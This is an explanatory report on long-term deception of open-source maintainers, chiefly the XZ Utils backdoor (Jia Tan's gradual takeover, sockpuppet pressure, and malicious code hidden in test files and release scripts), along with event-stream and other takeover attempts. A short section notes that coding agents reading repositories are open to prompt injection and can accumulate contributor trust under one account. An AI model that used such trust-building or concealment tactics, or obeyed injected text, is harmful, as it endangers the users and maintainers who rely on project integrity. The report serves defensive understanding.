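# Long-term deception of open-source maintainers and what it means for AI agents in open-source projects

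## How does a stranger become trusted in an open-source project?

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. Volunteers write a great deal of it, and companies build on their work. It may make up more than 90% of the code in a commercial application, according to *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues, 2023). This makes a popular project an attractive target, because harmful code added to it reaches everyone who installs it, through software they already trust. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack. Many of these attacks use quick methods, such as stealing a password. In a long con, the attacker does useful work on a project for months or years, earns the trust of the people who run it, and then misuses the access that trust brings. The best-documented case is the backdoor discovered in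 March 2024 in XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools.

Most of a long con looks exactly like honest help, so this section starts by following one small change from an honest contributor to a user's computer.

### One change, from a stranger to a user

Suppose a programmer notices that a small library for reading dates gets leap years wrong. She copies the project's repository (its code and full history of changes) from a hosting site such as GitHub, fixes the bug in her copy and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project can accept or reject. Anyone with an account can do this. Users don't have to trust her yet, because none of them get her fix until the project accepts it.

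Servers then build the proposed version and run the project's tests on it, which is called continuous integration (CI). A maintainer, someone with authority to accept changes or publish releases, reads the fix, perhaps asks for corrections, and merges it into the project's code. Everyone downstream then depends on how well the maintainer read it, which varies a lot. *Committed to Trust* (2022), a study based on 27 interviews with people who own, maintain or contribute to projects, lists code from unknown people and too few reviewers among the particular difficulties of open source. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports that a participant at a July 2025 meeting of US government agencies said no one is really reviewing the code. That is one anonymous remark and can't be true of every project, but in a library with a single maintainer it is nearly true of the maintainer's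 own changes, which no one else reads unless a user happens to look.

The fix stays in the repository until the next release. To make a release, a maintainer starts a build, which turns the source into the packaged file that people download (the release archive), and uploads that file to a package registry, a public service such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Users are therefore trusting whoever holds publishing rights, the build machinery and the registry's administrators. The archive may differ from the code in the repository, so someone who has read the whole repository may not have read what users install. A participant at an industry meeting in March 2025 said that "build scripts is where everyone has blind spots" (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025, *S3C2 Summit 2025-03*).

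A Linux distribution such as Debian adds another step. Its packagers build the project's release for the distribution and offer it from the distribution's own servers, so the user also trusts the packagers, who mostly trust the project. The user's machine then often fetches the new version automatically. The user may never have heard of the date library, because another program pulled it in. Ladisa and colleagues point out that there are so many such dependencies that careful review is impractical for any one consumer, who has to rely on the community to notice trouble in time.

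### From first patch to publishing rights

Suppose the programmer comes back with more fixes. The maintainers accept them more readily because they recognise her name. She starts answering bug reports and reviewing other people's pull requests, and eventually becomes a regular contributor, with influence but no formal power. She gains formal power when the maintainers give her commit access, which is permission to change the project's code without another person's approval. The right to publish releases is often granted separately because it belongs to an account on the registry, though in a small project she might get both on the same day.

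Large projects tend to write their requirements down. *How to Gain Commit Rights in Modern Top Open Source Communities?* (2024) analyses leading communities' policies on who qualifies for commit access, which it treats as a sign of trust as well as a gain in privileges. In snarky.ca's *Becoming an OSS project maintainer is about trust*, a core developer describes the procedure for CPython, the standard version of the Python programming language. An existing developer nominates the candidate, explains why, and promises to keep an eye on the first few commits. If a couple of colleagues support the nomination and nobody objects, the candidate gets commit rights. They judge restraint at least as much as skill, because sooner or later a core developer will commit something that nobody double-checks. Someone who can't write C, the language of much of CPython's core, may still get commit rights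 if the others trust them to leave the C code alone.

Other projects have been far more casual. Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* describes a popular 2013 blog post in which the developer Felix Geisendörfer advised lone maintainers to give commit access to anybody who sends a pull request. Dominic Tarr, who handed the npm package event-stream to a stranger who then misused it, cited that post and said sharing such rights had been common practice since npm's early days. Debian is far stricter. Newcomers have to study its manual and work with a mentor, and an existing maintainer has to confirm who they are at a face-to-face meeting.

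That in-person meeting is unusual. Ladisa and colleagues note that open-source collaborators don't necessarily know each other's real identities, and that even an anonymous account gains trust by continuing to contribute good work. This is reasonable, since a few volunteers spread over several countries have no personnel department to check passports, and they can judge a fix by inspecting it but not by knowing who wrote it. Hamer and colleagues report that participants at the government meeting contrasted this with commercial software, where a buyer knows the vendor but can't see how the software was made, while in open source the work is visible but the person behind it isn't. Some organisations do now check the identity of every maintainer they depend on, and participants warned that without such safeguards an adversary can easily use sockpuppets, accounts that pose as independent people.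 It is less clear how much these checks would achieve, at least where they come down to nationality, because Open Source Security (2025) argues that a state's attacker would simply pretend to come from another country.

Maintainers who judge an account by its record of good fixes can see what it did but not why. Lin and colleagues report that practitioners at the industry meeting thought a single commit reveals very little about its author's intent, and that a contributor's whole history reveals more. That is sound against most attackers, but in a long con the attacker has built the history in order to appear trustworthy.

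### Why the decision so often falls to one tired person

Most projects don't have enough people for a nomination with supporters and objectors. In August 2025 Open Source Security examined the 11.8 million projects then listed in ecosyste.ms, a public catalogue, and found that about 7 million had a single maintainer. Another 4 million had no maintainer count, so roughly nine in ten projects with a known count had only one. Even among the roughly 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads a month, about half have one maintainer. Many maintainers also look after several packages, and ecosyste.ms now lists 1.9 million maintainers for 12.1 million packages. These figures presumably miss helpers whom the registries don't list, but the error won't be large enough to change the overall conclusion.

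Ingress NGINX is an extreme case of this mismatch. It directs incoming web traffic for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and about half of environments built to run on cloud servers relied on it. For years, one or two people developed it after work and at weekends, according to Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025). The maintainers repeatedly asked for help but never got enough. The project's parent organisation eventually decided to retire it, and in Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026) its committees warned users that the tool would get no security fixes after March 2026.

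Money is part of the explanation. *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports on a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers by Tidelift, a company that pays some of them. The 60% figure depends somewhat on the question. When Tidelift asked about sources of income, 47% said they got nothing for maintaining projects, within a point of earlier years, and only 24% counted it as part of a salaried job. The work also wears people down. In Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, 22% of maintainers said they had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. The most common reason was competing demands from life and work (54%), followed by lost interest (51%) and burnout (44%).

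When a polite, competent stranger starts fixing things in such a project, the maintainer has no time to vet them. Turning the offer down means carrying on alone or letting the project die, as Ingress NGINX did, and the overwhelming majority of people who offer help mean well. Tarr said afterwards that the stranger "looked like someone who was actually trying to help me". The usual advice also encourages maintainers to accept help. Sonar, for example, suggests shared ownership as one way to keep exhausted maintainers going. This is good advice, but a long con also depends on the maintainer sharing ownership.

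### What the long con gets past

Attackers have easier ways in than years of volunteer work, and each gets past a different safeguard. The most common, in the attacks that Ladisa and colleagues surveyed, is the look-alike package. The attacker uploads a package with a name very similar to a popular one's and waits for developers to choose it by mistake. This only has to get past the developer's own check of the name. Because the attack never touches the real project, even excellent reviewers there couldn't stop it.

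Account theft, which comes second in the same survey, works by defeating the login. In September 2025 a phishing email tricked a developer into entering a one-time login code on a fake npm site, and the thieves used his account to alter at least 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week (Krebs on Security, 2025). The account could already publish, so they did not need to get anything past a reviewer. Later that month, after a self-spreading attack had published altered packages from other developers' accounts, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended logins that resist phishing (*Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*, 2025). Studying contributors' reputations would not have helped. *ARMS* (2025), a proposal for measuring such reputations, states that it cannot model the theft of a legitimate account, because the thief makes no genuine contributions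 to judge.

An attacker with money can also buy a project outright. Anchor Hosting's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* describes a buyer who paid a six-figure sum for a portfolio of plugins for WordPress, the website software. The plugins had a total of 400,000 installations, and the buyer's first change was malicious, according to InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026). The harm began eight months later, in April 2026, and WordPress.org then closed 31 plugins in a single day. Stronger login security would not have prevented this, because the buyer rightfully owned the accounts. The attack relied on users' trust in a familiar name, which the previous owner had earned.

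In a long con, the package and the login are genuine, and the person behind them really did the work. The project fails in its judgement about whom to promote. Code review then fails too, because commit access is by definition permission to skip someone else's approval. Participants at the industry meeting raised multi-party checks as a remedy, so that no change depends on one person. According to Lin and colleagues, they also observed that XZ Utils had only one main maintainer, which made his trust easy to win. A project with one main maintainer can't supply the second party unless it promotes a newcomer.

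### Coding agents as readers and as contributors

Everyone in this account so far has been human, but coding agents now appear at both ends of the path that the leap-year fix took. A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, runs commands and changes code over many steps with little supervision. It acts on behalf of an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it.

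AI agents read repositories to fix bugs, update dependencies or look for security problems. This could ease the shortage of reviewers, and Hamer and colleagues note that participants at the government meeting mentioned language models as a way to detect malicious commits. But some repositories contain material meant to harm or mislead their users. Unlike human readers, agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an AI model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

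Agents that contribute to a project open pull requests, respond to reviewers and build up a record under an account name. A project that judges accounts only by their work has no obvious point at which it would find out that one of them is run by an agent. The CPython developer writes at snarky.ca that the project gives commit rights to individuals and never to companies, because a company can't guarantee that whichever employee makes the commit knows what they are doing. That rule seems relevant to agents, but it is hard to say how it applies, because an agent's operator can replace the underlying model while the account keeps its name and history.

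## How did an attacker gain control of XZ Utils?

Lasse Collin and a few others designed XZ's compressed file format between 2005 and 2008, and Linux distributions came to rely on XZ Utils to compress their software packages and the Linux kernel. By 2021 Collin was maintaining it more or less alone, as an unpaid hobby. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) describe the project at that time as stagnant, with little development and about ten active people in its chat channel.

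XZ Utils was valuable to an attacker because it could be used to compromise OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH itself doesn't use XZ Utils, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions had modified it in a way that made it load XZ's core library, so code hidden in that library could interfere with logins. The backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected server without logging in.

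The attacker used the name Jia Tan, which here refers to whoever ran the account. Nobody has publicly identified them or shown that they were one person.

### Useful patches and impatient strangers

Jia Tan's GitHub account dates from January 2021, according to Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky. Jia Tan first wrote to XZ's mailing list on 29 October 2021, submitting a small settings file for text editors. A second patch followed a month later, and then several more. Russ Cox, a Google researcher who wrote *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), thinks these patches look fine even in retrospect. Collin merged the first of them on 7 February 2022. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, and Przymus and Durieux consider the reviews reasonable, even for fairly complicated code. At this stage Jia Tan had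 no authority. Collin could read each patch before he accepted it, and he had no reason to distrust the sender.

One possible warning sign appeared in another project, libarchive. In November 2021 the same account proposed replacing a function there with a less secure version, and libarchive merged the change. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) calls this the first suspicious commit but leaves open whether it had anything to do with XZ. Collin would have had to go through a newcomer's work on other projects to find it, and libarchive's own reviewers had seen nothing wrong with the change.

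The complaints began in April 2022, after Jia Tan sent another patch on 19 April. An account called Jigar Kumar complained that the patch would take years to reach users. Collin had already merged four of Jia Tan's patches by then. Cox dates the first complaint to 22 April, but in Securelist's copy the message he quotes is dated 28 April and an earlier one is dated 27 April, so Cox's date is probably a mistake. On 19 May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether XZ for Java, a sister project that Collin also ran, still had a maintainer. Collin apologised the same day for being slow. He wrote that his resources were clearly too limited and that something had to change in the long term. He added that Jia Tan had been helping him outside the mailing list and might have a bigger role in future.

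In June the messages became harsher. Kumar wrote on 7 June that there would be no progress without a new maintainer, because the current one had lost interest or didn't care. Collin answered the next day that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues, along with some other things, had limited his "ability to care". He said that XZ was an unpaid hobby project, and again mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan. On 14 June Kumar wrote, "Right now you choke your repo." A week later Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health, told him to be aware of his limits, and suggested that he pass on one of his two projects. The next day Kumar asked Jia Tan on the list, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change in maintainership was in progress.

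Collin raised the bigger role himself on 19 May, when he had seen only Kumar's April grumbling and a fairly civil question from Ens. He wrote that summer that he had long been thinking about finding a co-maintainer. The June messages may well have made him act sooner, but they didn't give him the idea, so the record doesn't quite support Cox's view that the pressure worked.

In June 2022, Collin could see a helper who had done good work for eight months, a real backlog, and two users who were rude about it. Most maintainers have met rude users. On the night of the disclosure, Russ Allbery pointed out on a Debian mailing list the sad irony that Collin had followed the usual advice to share the work and not hold it up just because he couldn't vet every detail himself. Lucas (2024), in *Validating tarballs against git repositories*, agreed but added that a "likely fake person" had pushed Collin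 into it.

### From commit access to release archives

Collin gave Jia Tan more authority in several steps, and the sources disagree about when some of them happened. By September 2022 Jia Tan was posting plans for version 5.4.0 to the mailing list. Cox says Jia Tan joined the project's GitHub organisation, the shared account that holds its repositories, on 28 October, and notes that membership alone gave no special access. Przymus and Durieux instead say Jia Tan created the organisation and the repository on 12 December, which would have made Jia Tan their owner from the start. On 30 November Collin replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that reached both him and Jia Tan.

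On 30 December 2022, fourteen months after submitting a first patch, Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly, so Collin must have granted commit access by then. Before that, every change from Jia Tan had gone through Collin. Afterwards, Collin could still read the changes, but Jia Tan could merge them without waiting for his review.

Jia Tan gained the power to build release archives later, but sources differ by almost five months on when. Przymus and Durieux date Jia Tan's first release to 13 December 2022, while Cox dates it to 18 March 2023, with version 5.4.2. According to Collin's commit-by-commit review, published by Tukaani, the home of his compression projects, Jia Tan signed the repository tag for 5.4.2, but Collin built and signed the archive that people downloaded. Before the backdoored archives, Jia Tan built those for 5.4.3 to 5.4.6 and for 5.2.12, an update to an older series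 that the release notes of XZ Utils (2023) date to 4 May 2023. Collin is the most reliable source on this, since he knows which archives he built and each one carries its builder's signature.

Outside organisations then followed Collin in trusting Jia Tan. Google's OSS-Fuzz service automatically tests important open-source programs for errors. Lins and colleagues report that in March 2023 Jia Tan asked to replace Collin as the service's main contact for XZ, and Collin approved. In July Jia Tan asked for one XZ feature to be left out of the tests. A bot labelled the request "ready to merge" because the sender was a listed contact with a record of work on the project, and the change was soon added to OSS-Fuzz's configuration. A Google engineer later explained that developers alone decide which parts of their project OSS-Fuzz tests. That rule is sensible, since the people running a testing service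 can't know a project better than its maintainers do, but it made Google's check only as reliable as Collin's judgement of Jia Tan. Lins and colleagues conclude that becoming a maintainer should take more than a lot of work, because a determined group can easily do more than any single person.

The feature had arrived in June 2023, in patches from a newcomer called Hans Jansen. It brought a small gain in speed, and the backdoor later depended on it. Collin reworked part of the code himself before Jia Tan merged it. Przymus and Durieux say it is still unclear whether the patches were a genuine improvement or part of the attack. The feature worked as Jansen described, so Collin had no reason to doubt it in 2023.

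Most of Jia Tan's work that year was routine. Przymus and Durieux labelled every line in Jia Tan's commits by type and found more documentation and translations than program code. Jia Tan also maintained the automatic builds and tests, announced releases, and answered users' questions more often than Collin did. All of these had been Collin's jobs. Przymus and Durieux interpret this as a gradual takeover. In hindsight it was, but the successful handover to a co-maintainer that Collin had been hoping for would have looked the same.

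Collin was still checking Jia Tan's work. His review notes describe additions that he thought useless and accepted only because Jia Tan kept insisting, and others that he reverted within days. When Jia Tan uploaded an archive of version 5.4.4 that was clearly too large, Collin noticed and got it replaced. Before 5.4.5 became official, he saw that the file permissions in the archives were wrong. The simplest explanation was that Jia Tan had typed the wrong build command, but Jia Tan wouldn't admit to it, even though Collin remarks that this would have been the easiest way to stop his questions. Collin then built the archive himself, compared the two, found no difference except the permissions, and let the release go ahead. An unpaid maintainer could hardly be expected to do more, and the archive was in fact clean.

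On 19 January 2024, Jia Tan moved the last piece of infrastructure, XZ's website, to GitHub. Przymus and Durieux trace the move to a request from a user without a credible history on GitHub. In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), says that Jia Tan had access only to what was on GitHub, including the website's address. Collin had kept control of the main Tukaani website and his own copies of the repositories, so he could still publish from them after the disclosure, while GitHub had the project locked.

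### The backdoored versions

The sources also differ on when the attack itself began, mostly because they define its start differently. Cox starts it on 23 February 2024, while Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit to 22 January. In his notes, Collin identifies a January change as the first one preparing for the backdoor. Jia Tan added the files containing most of the backdoor on 23 February and published version 5.6.0 the next day.

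On 26 February, Debian added the new version to its unstable edition, which developers use for testing. The next day, Jia Tan began emailing Richard W.M. Jones, a Fedora developer, about including it in Fedora 40. In early March, users of Red Hat's distributions began to see errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors in programs. Jia Tan responded as a conscientious maintainer would, with public explanations and supposed fixes, and on 9 March released version 5.6.1, which contained a revised backdoor.

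Collin still trusted Jia Tan at this point. On 20 March he wrote in *MAINTAINERS*, a proposed change to the Linux kernel's list of maintainers, that "Nowadays Jia Tan is the other maintainer". Cox sees this as housekeeping, with no sign of bad intent, but points out that it would have given Jia Tan a way to send changes to the kernel.

Unknown accounts then applied pressure again, this time to Debian. On 25 March Hans Jansen, silent for nine months, asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1. Two more unknown accounts backed the request within about a day, saying that the new version would fix their Valgrind errors. Thorsten Glaser, a Debian developer, objected to anyone but the package's Debian maintainer making such a large update, and asked whether that maintainer was still active. One of the accounts replied that Debian should skip the policy debate and fix the problem. Debian adopted 5.6.1 on 27 March.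 Glaser had asked a good question, but it was about who should upload the new version. Nobody in the exchange had a reason to ask whether the version itself was safe, because it came from the XZ project's own maintainer.

On 29 February, as part of an unrelated cleanup, a developer proposed that systemd, the service manager whose library connected OpenSSH to XZ, stop loading XZ's library automatically. The systemd maintainers merged the change on 5 March. Cox thinks it would have defeated the attack. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attacker knew the change was coming and hurried, while Przymus and Durieux attribute the timing to the approaching releases of Red Hat and Debian. Both explanations are guesses about motive, and both could be true.

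### Why reviewers missed it

The backdoor was in two places, and neither looked odd for a compression project. Most of it was in binary test files. A compression library needs sample files to check that it handles good and damaged input correctly, and reviewers can't read these like source code. XZ's documentation had said long before Jia Tan arrived that many of the samples had no better source than the files themselves. The other part was a build script that activated the backdoor, which was in the release archives but not in the repository. Archives normally contain some generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra script was not suspicious in itself.

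Someone who read the whole repository would therefore have found unreadable test data but nothing that used it to do harm. Collin decided to leave the files in the project's history because they are harmless without the missing script. To detect the attack in the archive, a reader would have had to notice that one familiar build script differed from its usual version.

Lins and colleagues consider several safeguards, including a rule that a second person must approve every change. XZ had no such rule, and with two maintainers it would have meant Collin approving everything Jia Tan wrote. That would probably have helped, but it might not have been enough. In late February, Jia Tan also wrote a change that quietly disabled one of XZ's own protections, and Cox found that the repository lists Collin as the committer. Cox considered whether the entry was forged but thought it more likely that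 Collin had overlooked the flaw, and Collin's later review found no signs of forgery. So a second person with long experience of the code apparently committed a sabotaged change without noticing the problem. A rule about the repository also would not have covered the script, which was never added to it.

The comparison that Collin made for 5.4.5 is more promising. Comparing an independent build of 5.6.0 with Jia Tan's archive should have revealed the altered script. In 2023, this kind of check depended on one man being suspicious about file permissions. Reproducible builds and provenance records, which are methods for making such comparisons routine, have since received much more attention.

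Przymus and Durieux found that only eight of Jia Tan's commits were malicious, all of them from 2024. They collected 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages, used software to label 91,263 changed lines by type, and then reviewed the commits and conversations by hand. Collin likewise says that purging the malicious files would have meant dropping eight commits. Jia Tan was the author of 690 commits, according to a count on a security mailing list, which would make a little over one in ninety malicious. The true share is somewhat higher, because the count covered every branch of the repository and so included some changes more than once.

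The attack needed both permission to change the repository and the position of maintainer, although they write that Jia Tan doesn't seem to have exploited the permission and used the position instead. The eight commits were changes to the repository, and Jia Tan personally merged the crucial test files. They also give the length of the whole affair as 2.6 years, but their first and last dates, 29 October 2021 and 28 March 2024, are two years and five months apart.

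In hindsight, people have also suspected harmless commits. Many were suspicious of a change in which Jia Tan shortened the project's instructions for reporting security problems. Collin explains that he had already asked Jia Tan to simplify similar pages and thought the shorter version was reasonable. If people pick out the wrong commits even when they know Jia Tan was an attacker, a maintainer who didn't know had little chance of spotting the malicious ones. Przymus and Durieux concede that the overall pattern of activity is very hard to distinguish from that of an enthusiastic volunteer. Researchers have tried to detect malicious contributors from data, but the prospects are mixed.

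### How Andres Freund found it

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL database developer who works at Microsoft, was using Debian's unstable edition, not reviewing XZ. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), describes a few odd symptoms over several weeks, with remote logins using a lot of processor time and Valgrind reporting errors. He measured a failed login at about 0.8 seconds with the new XZ library and 0.3 without it. He traced the delay to the library and then worked back to the release archives.

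He first thought that someone had tampered with Debian's package and sent a preliminary report to Debian's security team. When he realised that the problem came from XZ itself, he told a private list where Linux distributions share security problems. He chose not to file a bug with XZ because its maintainers appeared to be involved. He published his findings on 29 March. He considered whether someone had broken into an innocent committer's computer, but thought this less likely because the committer had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists over a number of weeks.

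Freund added that he was not a security researcher. Przymus and Durieux call the discovery partly luck, and it was lucky that someone persistent enough to investigate a half-second delay was using an affected system. But the discovery also depended on how distributions work. Debian gives new versions to developers and volunteers for testing before it releases them to everyone else, and Freund could inspect all the software involved without asking anyone's permission. The delay for testing worked as a safeguard, even though no one had designed it with a malicious maintainer in mind. According to Freund, the backdoored versions had not yet spread widely, and the distributions that included them had mostly done so in pre-release editions.

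Linux distributions responded within hours. Debian went back to an older version on 28 March, before the public announcement, and Red Hat announced the next day that the backdoored code had reached Fedora's development edition and the Fedora 40 beta. Jones wrote that any commit or release by "Jia Tan" or "Hans Jansen", going back two years or more, was suspect until proven otherwise. He was almost certain that the names weren't real. Jerry James replied on Fedora's mailing list that Jia Tan's GitHub account had also contributed to libarchive.

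### Who was behind it?

It is well established that the Jia Tan account contributed for more than two years, received authority from Collin in stages, added the malicious files, and signed the two backdoored archives, but almost everything beyond that is inference.

The complaining accounts probably belonged to the same operation. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of their email addresses appear nowhere else online, not even in data stolen from websites. Securelist notes that the addresses follow a similar pattern, that Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens made similar mistakes in English, and that the accounts that pressed Debian in 2024 used the same kind of address. The accounts also repeatedly asked for whatever suited Jia Tan.

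The evidence that the other accounts were sockpuppets is circumstantial, though. Przymus and Durieux found similar patterns of brief, focused activity among them, but no direct links. Eight new people joined the 29 earlier users on the mailing list during the months when Jia Tan was gaining trust, and six of the eight were active only then. They may have been ordinary users, since many people write to a software project once, when they have a problem. Contrary to the claim that the complainers never came back to the list, Ens wrote to Collin again in early March 2024, asking when the next version of XZ for Java was due and comparing its speed with that of the main program on a 1.2-gigabyte file. A sockpuppet could have sent this message to keep up appearances, but an actual user of XZ for Java would have written much the same thing. Kumar, who abused the maintainer and demanded a new one,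 is a much stronger candidate for a sockpuppet than Ens. The accounts at Debian are stronger candidates still, because they urged the adoption of a version that was already backdoored.

Securelist offers three explanations. A small team may have run the operation from the start, or one person may have operated all the accounts. In the third explanation, Jia Tan was a real volunteer whom a team manipulated in early 2024, and the complaints of 2022 were a coincidence. The best evidence for the third is that Jia Tan made the malicious commits at hours that didn't fit the account's earlier habits. But Securelist notes that a rushed attacker or a second team member would explain the odd hours equally well. The third explanation also requires Jansen's patches of June 2023 to have been innocent, even though Jansen came back in 2024 to promote the backdoored release. It is possible, but it requires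 more coincidences than the other two.

Attempts to locate Jia Tan have been unsuccessful. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted the time zones on 690 commits. Of these, 676 were in a zone that covers China and several of its neighbours, ten were in UTC+3, and four were in UTC+2. Colomar suspected that the fourteen exceptions came from trips to an intelligence agency. Joey Hess (2024), in the same discussion, objected that Collin had committed many of these changes on Jia Tan's behalf, which can alter the recorded time zone. Colomar then found a mistake in his own analysis with the help of a script from Jacob Bachmeyer (2024). Collin's review gives equally mundane reasons. In one case, he and Jia Tan had agreed to put a change in Collin's name because Collin had written much of it. The extra time zones would fit Finland, which is a more ordinary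 explanation than trips to an intelligence agency.

The security researcher Dave Aitel has suggested that the operation fits the pattern of APT29, a group that many governments and researchers link to Russian foreign intelligence. The attacker's patience suggests someone with money or a salary, but nobody has published evidence connecting the attack to a particular state.

### Two years of cleaning up

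GitHub suspended Collin's account along with Jia Tan's. By 30 March, Collin had posted a first statement, which Solar Designer (2024) copied into the discussion below Freund's report. That same day, he stopped the project's email from reaching Jia Tan. GitHub restored his account on 2 April and the repositories a week later. Debian shut down its automatic builds to reinstall the machines that ran them, in case the backdoor had compromised them. The company behind Ubuntu delayed a beta release by a week and rebuilt every program in it, although no finished version of Ubuntu had contained the backdoor. As far as Przymus and Durieux know, nobody used the backdoor against a real target.

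Collin then had to review everything Jia Tan had done. His review covers changes from December 2022 onwards, month by month, and most entries are just "OK". He found that the earlier archives Jia Tan had built were clean. On 29 May 2024 he published the finished review together with version 5.6.2, the first clean release in the series. In his statement as Larhzu, he promised an article about how the backdoor got in and what people could learn from it, but by January 2025 it was taking much longer than he had expected and he would no longer estimate a date.

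In August 2025, researchers at the firmware security company Binarly found at least 35 container images on the public site Docker Hub that still included the backdoor. A container image is a packaged copy of a system that developers download and build on. It doesn't change after it is built, so Debian's quick return to a clean version did not fix the copies that already existed. Debian declined to remove its own affected images, saying they were outdated development builds of historical interest that nobody should be running. That is defensible for an archive, but an automated process that fetches an old image by name will do so regardless of why it was kept.

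Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people who interacted with the project after the disclosure, only five of whom had been active in the months just before. They describe the project as more active than it was before Jia Tan arrived. Sam James, a developer of the Gentoo distribution, became a second maintainer. The added activity seems to have affected Collin's workload less than one might expect. He prepared version 5.8.3 himself on 31 March 2026 (Collin, 2026), and Tukaani lists James as a supporting maintainer of what is still "mostly a single-person project".

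## Which other maintainers have been deceived or pressured?

No other publicly known case lasted nearly as long as XZ Utils. In 2018, a stranger took over a popular package within weeks because its author no longer wanted it. In 2026, attackers linked to North Korea gained control of a far more popular package, without contributing to it, by tricking its lead maintainer into installing malware. Maintainers have also faced pressure that may not have been part of an attack. In another case, researchers experimented on Linux kernel maintainers without their consent.

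### event-stream

Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream, a small JavaScript library for handling streams of data, for fun and to learn. By 2018 it had more than two million downloads a week, according to iTnews' *Unknown dev gets rights to popular module, adds crypto stealer*. Hillel Wayne, who analysed the incident, found that almost 4,000 packages relied on it directly or indirectly. Since 2014, Tarr had made no significant contribution and had only merged other people's changes.

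Then someone using the name right9ctrl emailed Tarr and offered to take over. Tarr earned nothing from the package and no longer used it, so he agreed. Snyk, a security company, reports that he made right9ctrl a contributor on GitHub with full publishing rights on npm, and that he later confirmed he no longer had publishing rights himself. Collin had kept checking the work after sharing XZ with Jia Tan, but Tarr gave event-stream away, so no experienced maintainer was left to check what right9ctrl published.

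It isn't clear how much right9ctrl did to earn control of event-stream. CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks, describes meaningful contributions that gradually won Tarr's trust. Wayne describes only an offer, which he dates to September 2018. The catalogue dates the release that prepared the attack to 4 September, so if both dates are right, Tarr handed over the package within four days of the offer. Snyk found that another npm account had published a harmless component on 5 August, which right9ctrl then added to event-stream. Even counting from that date, the attacker needed only about a month.

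BestHub's *event-stream NPM Trojan* reports that an update to that component on 5 October added code that stole from Bitcoin wallets. Later that month, a developer began investigating an odd warning from nodemon, a different tool, which eventually led to the code's discovery. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, npm's security team learned of the code on 26 November, removed the harmful versions and took ownership of event-stream. By then the code had been available for more than seven weeks.

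In *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr, writing as dominictarr (2018), warned that the compromise was not a one-off, because developers probably relied on many other modules that had become a burden to their authors. He was surely right about the burden, and an attacker who wants such a module may not need to contribute good work for years, because the author is already hoping that someone will take it over.

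### Pressure on F-Droid and OpenJS

F-Droid is an open-source app store for Android devices. In June 2020, according to Risky Biz News' *F-Droid narrowly avoided XZ-like incident in 2020* (2024), a new account submitted code to the project and other new accounts pressed the team to accept it. The code improved the store's search function, a change users had often requested but the maintainers hadn't found time to make. The maintainers reviewed the code and never merged it, because it contained an SQL injection vulnerability, a common flaw that can let an outsider interfere with a program's database. Hans-Christoph Steiner, a long-time F-Droid developer, recounted this in April 2024, days after the XZ disclosure. 404 Media quotes him calling it "a similar kind of attempt".

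Steiner had been less certain in 2020, when he couldn't tell whether the code was malicious or just sloppy and asked, "Or am I just paranoid?", according to the 404 Media passage in Techrights' *F-Droid Shows That Free Software is Actually Better at Preventing Back Doors* (2024). By 2024 he gave more weight to how people had behaved. The submitter had deleted their account as soon as the maintainers tried to review the code, and a lot of the attention had come from accounts he didn't recognise.

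SecurityWeek notes that some people who replied to Steiner doubted the SQL injection vulnerability was deliberate, and their doubt is reasonable. New developers often forget to guard against SQL injection. One of the people urging the merge was a longtime F-Droid contributor and another had worked on other projects, so those two were probably not sockpuppets. A frustrated newcomer might also delete their account after a long argument over a first contribution. Either way, F-Droid was safe because its maintainers did not merge unreviewed code, however many people asked them to.

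On 15 April 2024, two foundations warned all open-source maintainers about takeover attempts like the one on XZ. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a failed attempt at the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. The foundation's Cross Project Council had received a series of similarly worded emails, sent under different names but with overlapping GitHub-linked addresses. The senders asked for an urgent update to a popular project to "address any critical vulnerabilities", but didn't say which ones. They also asked the foundation to make them maintainers so that they could do the work, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Leaders Warn of XZ Utils-Like Takeover Attempts* reports.

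The foundation's team noticed a similar pattern in two popular projects that it didn't host. It alerted their leaders and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, according to the extract in *Other Attempts to Take Over Open Source Projects* (Schneier, 2024). The alert didn't name any of the three projects or publish the emails, so outsiders can't judge how serious the attempts were. They seem cruder than the XZ attack because the senders asked for authority before they had done much to earn it, and they approached a council, whose members could compare the messages, rather than a lone maintainer, who would have been an easier target.

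Ginn and Arasaratnam list warning signs, including persistent approaches from people the community barely knows and requests from newcomers to become maintainers. The list would have helped somewhat against right9ctrl. In the XZ case, it fits the complaining accounts much better than it fits Jia Tan, who had done months of good work before Collin himself suggested a bigger role.

### The hypocrite-commits experiment

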